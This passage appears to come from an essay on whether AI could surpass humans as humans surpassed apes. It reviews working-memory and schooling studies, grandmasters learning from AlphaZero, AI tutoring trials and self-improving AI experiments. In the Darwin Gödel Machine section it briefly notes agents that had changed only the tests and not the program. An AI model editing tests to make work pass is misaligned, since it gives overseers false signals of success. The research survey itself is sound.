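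Yudkowsky also considers whether the large gains came from thresholds that a species can cross only once. People learned to accumulate knowledge through language and became capable of abstract ideas such as algebra. If those two steps account for most of the gap, a better brain would not bring another gain of the same size. He thinks humans probably did cross such thresholds but sees little reason to think they were the last. People still can't rewrite their own thinking or carry out a billion steps of reasoning without a mistake. These limits are a good reason not to rule out further thresholds, but they don't show that crossing one would matter as much as acquiring language did.

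### One history with several causes

To separate the brain's contribution from culture's, an experimenter would need to raise some apes with culture and some people without it, and depriving people of culture would be monstrous. Penn and colleagues report that Tomasello and Rakoczy guess that a child who survived alone on a desert island would grow up with cognitive skills not very different from those of other apes. Penn and colleagues think language and culture alone can't explain the difference between humans and other apes, so they would presumably expect the child to be more capable than that.

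People have tried something like the second experiment by raising apes in close contact with humans and teaching some of them to use symbols. The apes learned a good deal, but none learned higher mathematics. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, and doubts that they would understand linear algebra even after a million years. If culture has little effect without a human brain, and a human brain can do little without culture, then neither accounts for most of humans' advantage over other apes, just as neither length nor width accounts for most of a field's area.

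Even a single case can show that two minds built from similar parts can differ so much that one regularly does things the other never does, even with teaching. By the test of reach in practice, that is a difference in kind, even if Darwin would have called it one of degree. It does not refute Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers, since apes might lack an ability that people have in full.

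But we can't tell from one case how often a change of this size would have such an effect, or whether a further change would have a similar one. There is also a selection effect, which Yudkowsky mentions: on planets where evolution never produced intelligence, nobody is there to notice. That evolution produced it here is therefore weak evidence that it was easy.

### From apes to AI

Other apes have neither language nor written knowledge to learn from. A language model starts with a large part of what people have written, so it already has the access to accumulated knowledge that helped our ancestors so much. If culture explains the human advantage over other apes, an AI can't gain the same advantage over humans merely by acquiring human culture. It would have to add to human knowledge or pass it on better than people do.

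In the model above, raising $r$ from 99% to 100%, or perfect copying, increases long-run growth from 1% to 2% a generation. This is a large difference, but growth is still a steady percentage. AI generations might be much shorter than human ones, but that would also be a difference of degree. Growth would accelerate only if something else changed, for example if each generation became better at improving what it inherited. Yudkowsky expects this of an AI that redesigns its own core. Human evolution offers no direct test of his claim because people never had that ability.

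If people surpassed other apes mainly by having more neurons, the closest parallel in AI is training larger models, which needs no new design. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference was instead in the brain's algorithms, partly because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so a larger brain alone would not have taken so long to evolve. Nobody has compared the workings of human and chimpanzee brains in enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

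The comparison is also an uncertain guide to whether an AI could teach us what it discovers. People can learn new ideas by questioning an AI, working through examples and inventing new notation, whereas a chimpanzee can't ask what a word means. Yudkowsky doubts that people could learn everything this way, because some people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He admits that every future technology we can now imagine seems understandable to humans, but this is weak evidence, since people can only imagine technologies that they can at least partly understand.

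## Experiments on people: training, teaching and working with AI

Machines already play chess and Go better than anyone, so researchers can measure how much of the machines' knowledge people pick up by studying with them. Other studies measure how much training and schooling improve the brain itself, and how people's work changes when they gain or lose an AI's help. These studies are evidence about teachability, reach in practice, and how much people can change their own core. Most last hours or weeks, so they can't show what people could do with unlimited time.

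### Training working memory

If people could enlarge their working memory by practising, they might get better at almost everything that needs thought, including learning. A typical exercise is the n-back task, in which someone watches a sequence of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one n steps earlier, where n might be three.

Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (2016) combined 87 publications that compared people who trained their working memory with people who spent the time on something else. The results, which *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises, depend on how closely the test resembled the training. The effect size, Hedges' $g$, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

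| What the test measured | Effect of training ($g$) | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person would beat |
|---|---|---|
| The trained task, or one very like it | about 0.8 | 79% |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 | 62% |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension, arithmetic | under 0.1 | at most 54% |

On an IQ scale, a $g$ of 0.1 is 1.5 points, and even that may be an overestimate. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that the five largest effects on nonverbal reasoning came from studies with fewer than 20 people in each group and only one reasoning test. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's scores rose. If the trained group gains two points and the control group loses three for no known reason, the study records a benefit of five points, though three of them have nothing to do with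 training. The paper's own randomised trial also found no good evidence of a benefit.

People in these studies typically trained for only ten or twelve hours on one kind of task. The results are strong evidence that no quick exercise improves the whole core, but they provide almost no evidence about the effects of ten years of varied practice, which school comes closest to providing.

### Schooling and intelligence scores

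Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates of how an extra year of education affects intelligence scores. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*, the estimates came from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and put the gain at roughly one to five IQ points for each extra year. The researchers could not randomly assign when children left school, so they used three substitutes for an experiment.

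The first uses the birthday cut-off for starting school. Two children born a few weeks apart can differ by a whole year of schooling, and the child with the extra year scores about 5.2 IQ points higher after allowing for age. Another compares people who were at school before and after a government raised the leaving age, and gives a gain of about 2.1 points per year of schooling. Norway, for example, extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. A study of over 100,000 Norwegian men who took an IQ test for military service at 19 estimated the gain at 3.7 points a year, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*.

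The remaining method follows people who took an intelligence test when they were young and compares those who went on to more education with those who did not. It gives an estimated gain of 1.2 points for each year of higher education, but *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that errors in the first test inflate this figure. Suppose future students have an average true score of 110, other people average 100, and 80% of the variation in test scores within each group comes from differences in true scores. If one person from each group scores 105, the future student was probably a little unlucky and has a true score of about 106, while the other person was probably a little lucky and has a true score of about 104. On a second test they would differ by two points on average, even if university had no effect on the student's score.

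The estimates for basic schooling don't have this problem, and they are much larger than any gains from memory training, but it is less clear what they measure. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes the main purpose of schooling as training specific knowledge and skills, but says it might also improve reasoning, either by teaching better strategies or by stimulating changes in the brain. Higher scores might also partly reflect skill at taking tests. The yearly gain can't simply be multiplied by twelve, because the studies mostly compare people whose schooling differs by a year or two.

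Schooling even has a feedback loop. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic differences between people to estimate effects in both directions, and finds that schooling raises intelligence and that intelligence leads to more schooling. One standard deviation of schooling, 3.6 years, raises intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations, and the reverse effect is about as large. Taking both figures as 0.57, a person who gained one unit of intelligence would get enough extra schooling to gain another $0.57^2 \approx 0.32$ units, which would lead to more schooling, and so on. The total is

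$$1 + 0.57^2 + 0.57^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.57^2} \approx 1.5$$

So the loop would add about half of the original gain and then run out, much like Chalmers's series of shrinking improvements. This is only a rough illustration, because people go through their education only once. Still, it suggests that a process can be recursive without growing much. Schooling also leaves the brain's learning rules unchanged, whereas embryo selection, for example, could change how the brain develops.

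### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked, then tried to teach it to four grandmasters. Because AlphaZero was trained without human games, its chess concepts could differ from ours.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its network converts the board into thousands of numbers, and its search explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took a continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several worse ones, and recorded the network's numbers after each move. They then looked for a vector $v$, a list of weights for those numbers, such that

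$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ stands for the numbers in the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ for those in a worse one. They favoured vectors in which most of the weights were zero. Such a vector represents something that the better continuation has more of, perhaps more active pieces. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

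This method produces a great many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. To find advanced ones, Schut and colleagues used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker.

They next checked whether each concept could be taught, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. The student had to understand chess but agree with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students improved more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games, so they were learning something specific. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Because the test also required a student that didn't already know the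 concept, this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge was unteachable.

Finally, they tested for novelty by trying to reconstruct each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every thousand candidates passed both filters.

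In one of the resulting puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 first, then retreated to e3 when a black pawn attacked it. This apparently pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, even though the usual count values the queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

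All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. They first tried puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
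| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error for these results is at least 0.3. The improvement would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

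A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, whereas student networks did. Seeing a dozen strange solutions might simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players of this standard look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. In the abstract of their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), they made the bolder claim that AlphaZero may have knowledge beyond what people know but "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

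The experiment can't support that claim for everything AlphaZero knows. The researchers chose concepts that another learner could pick up from a few examples, and they searched only for those that could be represented by a single list of weights, most of them zero. The grandmasters would never have been shown knowledge that was spread across the whole network in more complex ways. Chess also makes teaching unusually easy, because teacher and pupil share the board, the rules and the goal, and a pupil can play out a line to see why it works. An AI might have to teach new vocabulary first in a science that has no established terms for its discovery.

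The study may also underestimate what people can learn. The grandmasters had little time and could not question AlphaZero or try their own moves against it. A longer course that allowed both might have raised their scores further.

### Go players before and after AlphaGo

Soon after DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016, professional Go players could practise with superhuman programs at home. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

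They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the player's move and after KataGo's preferred move. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the player has lost three percentage points and the move scores 97. By this measure, professionals improved very little over 66 years, then improved sharply after 2016 and 2017.

Moves that created a sequence nobody had played before in the recorded games improved the most. They used to score about 0.61 points below other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, but afterwards the difference was about 0.09. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in their games, and with better results.

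Players evidently learned something more general than a list of the program's moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that professionals' choices have matched those of AI programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy and pass on the programs' solutions. Shin and colleagues tested whether copying could explain all of the improvement. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent. Players could hardly have memorised the right replies in these positions, but their play there improved too. They also played better immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line.

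The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs were responsible, since something else might have changed in 2016. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean players without access to the software during their army service did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which younger players gained more than older ones, and the overall gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

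A quick rise followed by a plateau suggests that players absorbed much of what they could learn from the programs, rather than entering a period of accelerating growth. Players are still far behind the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, an Elo rating of 5,185 and reports that no person has exceeded 3,900. A gap of 1,285 points means the weaker player should win about one game in 1,600, although the comparison is rough because the program earned its rating against other programs. Part of the gap comes from search, since a program examines thousands of positions before each move and people can't learn to do that by understanding the program's ideas.

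Go therefore gives different results on two of the tests. People can learn at least some of what the programs found, including how to find good new moves for themselves. But professionals with a rich tradition and strong incentives to win had missed those improvements for decades, and they still can't play as the programs do. Nobody knows how long they would have taken to find the improvements without AI.

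### Learning with AI and learning from it

Someone who plays a brilliant move because a computer recommended it has not necessarily learned anything. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) separated performance with an AI's help from learning by giving pupils an AI and then taking it away. The experiment involved nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, it took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

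One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice grades compared with control | Exam grades compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
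| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Pupils with GPT Base did better while they had it, but worse than the control group once they lost it. Bastani and colleagues think these pupils used it as a crutch. GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, but as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, this is not evidence that it taught pupils more than a textbook would have. The practice grades of pupils with GPT Tutor more than doubled, but the pupils retained almost none of the gain.

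Both programs used GPT-4, which is now old. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran similar trials with GPT-5 and 1,222 adults. In their first experiment, some participants did twelve fraction problems with an AI that already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". They then lost access to the AI without warning and were given three more problems. They got 57% of these right and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout got 74% right and skipped 11%.

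That comparison was unfair to the AI group. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass that check without knowing any mathematics. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more of the weakest people remained in the AI group. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before anyone had access to the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

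The remaining gap came mostly from people who used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect prior differences between the groups. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and 15 minutes of fraction problems is a poor guide to the effects of using AI for years.

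An AI can also teach well if someone designs it to. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found in an experiment with 274 people that ChatGPT's hints raised scores by 17%, compared with under 2% for people who had no help, and did at least as well as human tutors' hints. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* also cites a randomised physics trial in which university students learned more, at least immediately, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes.

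Newer models don't seem to improve learning much more than older ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used the much stronger ChatGPT-4. It suggests that most coursework didn't need the extra ability. How people use the AI appears to matter more than which model they use, at least for material that both models can handle.

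Evidence from outside experiments is less certain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial mathematics platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do and learned less from them. Nobody assigned those students to use AI, so other changes in their habits could have contributed. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because companies record what people do with AI but not what they can do without it.

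AI greatly improves what a person can do with external resources, while their core may improve, stay the same or get worse. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then GPT Base was perhaps part of the pupils' minds during practice, and the exam tested them without it. That defence works only if the AI is reliably available, and it doesn't help when people need their own knowledge to judge whether the AI is right.

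### People and AI working together

People working with AI did better on average than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$), even though people might have been expected to add what the AI lacked. These averages come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

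The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, two of which appear below.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
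| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems analysed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it do so at the wrong times. A simple calculation supports the idea that the problem is judging when to overrule the AI. If the person's mistakes and the AI's mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% of the time on reviews. The pairs came close to that limit on birds but fell far short on reviews, where they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

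Most of those experiments used older, specialised AI and asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.35$).

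Some details changed. The earlier analysis found no significant benefit from having the AI explain its advice, but in the newer one, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that planned such a division in advance. These are correlations across studies, so the experiments with explanations or divided work may also have differed in other ways.

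The comparison with the better of the two also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Since the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the systems in it are presumably well behind today's best.

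These results matter for a strict definition of superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues set aside, that requires a system to do about as well alone as with human help. On some narrow tasks, AI already does better alone than with the help it actually gets. But this reflects how people used the AI's advice, and a person who knew when to defer to it would never have made the result worse. Neither analysis shows what people and AI could achieve together on harder problems. The 2024 analysis required a score for the person alone and for the AI alone, so it left out any task that only the two together could do.

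## Experiments on AI systems that improve themselves

An AI system's scaffold, its weights and the code that trains its successor are all files that a program can change, and researchers have let AI systems change each of them. These experiments are the most direct evidence about whether AI can use its abilities to improve itself. They are weaker evidence about how the rate of improvement changes over time, because most ran for only a few rounds. They also can't show which kinds of self-improvement are impossible for people.

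### Rewriting the scaffold

The nearest parallel to human tool use is an AI agent that improves its own scaffold while its weights stay fixed. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help, but nobody can prove this for most real changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

Their system began with one programming agent. It consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then produced 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel, by repeating these steps:

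1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

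The program in the first step gives each agent a weight that depends on its score $a$ and its number of working children $n$:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(a - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four children its weight falls to 0.1, which is still about twice the weight of a childless agent that scores 20%. Weak agents keep a small chance of being selected because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's lineage included two such drops in score.

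Zhang and colleagues used two sets of tasks: fixing real problems in open-source software (SWE-bench Verified) and completing exercises in several programming languages (Polyglot). They also ran versions of the system with one part missing.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
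| No archive: only the latest agent can be a parent | 23% | 14% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every change has no recursion, but it still gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Letting the improved agents make changes added 11 more, so recursion accounts for a little over a third of the total gain. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the reduced versions cost about $10,000.

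The scores are probably somewhat inflated too, because they come from the same tasks that guided the search. The agent scored 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, and its gain over the starting agent fell from 24 points to 16.5.

The improvements are easy to understand. The agents gave themselves a way to view a few lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also learned to make several attempts and choose the best, and to try again if they had changed only the tests and not the program. Human programmers had already built an agent that scored 51% on the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model. By the tests of teachability and reach in practice, the agents' self-improvement differs from human self-improvement at most in degree.

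Other models can use the improved scaffold, much as another person could use Otto's notebook, but the benefit varies. On SWE-bench, it raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%. The system developed another scaffold on Polyglot, with a different model attempting the tasks, and that scaffold raised the scores of two Claude models by only a little over one point each.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its weights, its archive or the rule for choosing parents. By contrast, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such systems are still exceptions. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) observes that a fixed program nearly always does the improving.

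A scaffold can also hold written instructions for particular jobs, much like a craftsman's manual. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a benchmark on which instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while instructions written by language models brought no measurable gain. This gap suggests that the models are worse at writing useful instructions than at following them, though several research groups are working on the problem.

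### Training on data the model made

Training a model on its own output changes its core, the weights, but only in the way that practice changes a pianist's brain. In a common method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. Training on those attempts makes similar reasoning more likely, and the new version of the model repeats the process. In later systems such as R-Zero, the model also invents the problems. One copy is trained to write problems near the limit of what another copy can solve.

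Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), starts from the problem that human writing is in limited supply. One method has a model write a large and varied body of text about the contents of a small, specialised collection of documents, then trains a model on that text. Another uses a fixed amount of human text to generate more training text, which improves a model's basic abilities without help from a more advanced model.

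A model can learn from text that contains no new facts because training is inefficient, and a model that has seen a fact only once, in a single wording, often can't use it. Similarly, a student who explains a chapter to herself in five different ways learns more than she would by reading it once. Both make better use of information that was already available, so this kind of self-improvement has a close human counterpart.

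In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that a system cut off from the world could keep improving only if its feedback stays in line with the real goal, its experience covers everything the goal involves, and it has enough computing power. He imagines a program that proposes mathematical statements, tries to prove them, and has an automatic checker verify each proof. Each proved statement can help with the next, and the program might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers.

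Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty because a proof checker gives reliable feedback, but he notes that most subjects have nothing like it. He judged in 2024 that no existing way of training language models provided good enough feedback for language in general. If a system learns from a flawed measure of success, more training can take it further from what its builders wanted.

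Coverage can fail as well. Suppose one in every thousand documents mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes a thousand documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. A successor that trains only on those documents may never mention it, and no later generation can recover what is missing. Researchers call the general process model collapse. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lost the rarer parts of what they had learned.

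Mixing in some real data largely prevents this degradation, and nobody has to run a loop without any. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside information degrade, but that nobody knows how little is enough to prevent it. People would probably lose touch with the world in a similar way if they never did an experiment or read anyone outside their own circle.

### Solving more problems or solving them more often

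A model that trains on its own successes might learn to solve new kinds of problem. It might also just succeed more often at problems that it could already solve now and then. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99.4\%$ chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On a test that allows one attempt per problem, the model would usually appear unable to solve it.

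*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It compared original models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded answers that passed an automatic check. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the originals solved more problems when each had many attempts.

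An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. It solves 50 of them half the time, 40 of them 2% of the time, and the other 10 never. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first 50. On the next 40, the rate rises to 30% for 20 problems and falls to zero for the other 20, because training reinforced the usual approaches and the model stopped trying the unusual ones.

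| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 26% | 51% |
| 256 attempts each | 90% | 70% |

The trained model is nearly twice as good as the original on a first attempt, but it can solve fewer of the problems. The paper concludes that the original model sets the limit on the trained model's reasoning, because the original could already produce the same lines of thought. It also finds that distillation, in which a model trains on the answers of a different and usually stronger model, can add ways of reasoning that the learner lacked. If this is right, a model can become more reliable by practising alone but needs another model's answers to learn new ways of reasoning.

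Other researchers dispute this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with if the training follows a curriculum. The order of problems could matter because a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail all 256 attempts, and if only success earns a reward, it learns nothing from them. Easier problems that use some of the same steps could raise its success rate until it starts to earn rewards on the hard problem.

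Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which become more likely as $k$ grows. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts. Some of the original models' successes at large $k$ may be lucky guesses. This problem is smaller for programming tasks, since a random program almost never passes its tests.

The claim that the original model could already do a task means little without a limit on the number of attempts. AlphaZero began with random weights, so at first it chose its moves roughly at random. If a game requires 40 good moves, each the only good one among 30 options, a random player makes all of them about once in $10^{59}$ games. In that sense the untrained program could already play brilliantly. Training made it do so routinely, which is more than an improvement in reliability.

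The same holds for long tasks, because errors compound. Training that raises a model's success rate on each of ten steps from 2% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from about one in $10^{17}$ to 60%. The original model could complete each step given 256 attempts, but it could not complete the whole task in any practical number of attempts. So training that only makes success more frequent on short problems can still extend what a model can do in practice.

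Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. A model with a 2% success rate produces about five correct answers and 251 wrong ones in 256 attempts. If a proof checker or a good set of tests can identify the correct ones, the model is almost as useful as one that solves the problem outright. Otherwise, the reliable model is far more valuable, even if it could solve fewer problems given unlimited tries.

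Models may be unable to learn some skills at all from this sort of training. Chen and colleagues report that models can carry out certain search procedures step by step but can't learn from worked examples to do the same in their own reasoning. People have similar gaps. Chess grandmasters, for example, can follow a program's analysis on a screen but can't search thousands of positions in their heads.

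### Improving how later models are made

Some AI systems improve the process that produces the next model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program, tests each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Chen and colleagues report that it found faster code for multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying them is most of the computation in training a model. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres and simplified circuits in the company's AI chips.

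A faster program shortens the next model's training, and that model may then find further savings. But people chose the targets and the tests, so this resembles Ball's smiths using iron tools to make more iron. One round of successes also can't show how the savings will grow. If every round cuts training time by 1%, the time halves after 69 rounds. If the first round cuts it by 1% and each later saving is half the size of the last, the total saving never exceeds 2%.

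Cheaper training lets engineers make the same model for less money, or a larger one for the same money, but it doesn't change how the model learns. Other projects try to improve the learning procedure itself. Chen and colleagues mention POISE, which searches for new reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models. In a dissertation, Yang also uses an AI to search for better training methods, and finds that it can explore more possibilities than researchers could by hand. This is the most interesting kind of result by the self-application test, because an AI is redesigning a way of learning and not just using one. But exploring more possibilities is a difference in degree, and researchers can read the resulting algorithm.

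*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published attempt to hand the whole job of improving a model over to AI. AI agents managed the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks, without human intervention. The researchers entered the result in an NVIDIA competition in which everyone started from the same model and tried to make it better at logic puzzles.

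In each round, eight identical agents received a copy of the same training code, which people had written and checked. One agent trained the model without changing the recipe, to show how much scores varied by chance. Each of the other seven explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. They started the training runs, fixed errors and recorded the scores. Another agent compared the results, and a "meta agent" then rewrote the plan for the next round, following rules it couldn't edit.

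| Round | Internal score | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system came eighth out of roughly 4,000. In the third round, the agents found ways to raise the internal score greatly, mostly by training on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. The meta agent then asked instead for changes that might lower the internal score but improve the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the research process that went beyond ordinary optimisation.

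That seems too generous. People had written fixed rules requiring the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as the authority and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agent applied these rules sensibly, which many human researchers fail to do, but it didn't discover that the internal score could mislead. The system also consulted the leaderboard in every round, so the final 0.86 isn't a fully independent test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran only one such campaign, with one model and one benchmark.

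The recursion was also limited. Each round started from the original training code, not an earlier winner, and only the plan and the list of lessons carried over. The agents were training a puzzle-solver, which did none of their research. The leaderboard gains were 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which show no sign of acceleration, though four numbers near the top of a competition are very little evidence.

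An earlier version of the system worked more like a human research team, with specialists passing unfinished work to one another. It failed because accidental differences built up along with the intended improvements, until nobody could tell which change had helped. The same problem occurs in human culture when people copy a technique along with its useless parts. Shi and colleagues solved it in their system by giving up most of the accumulation, which is odd for a system meant to improve recursively.

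*EvoTrainer* (2026) reports a related experiment in which the AI also revised the tools it used to diagnose its training runs. On software tasks, where it had its largest lead over the human recipe, the AI's training recipe scored 38.2, compared with 33.8 for the recipe people had developed with the same data and code, and 30.2 without reinforcement learning. This shows that an AI can sometimes do this engineering better than the people it was compared with, but not that those people could not have done better.

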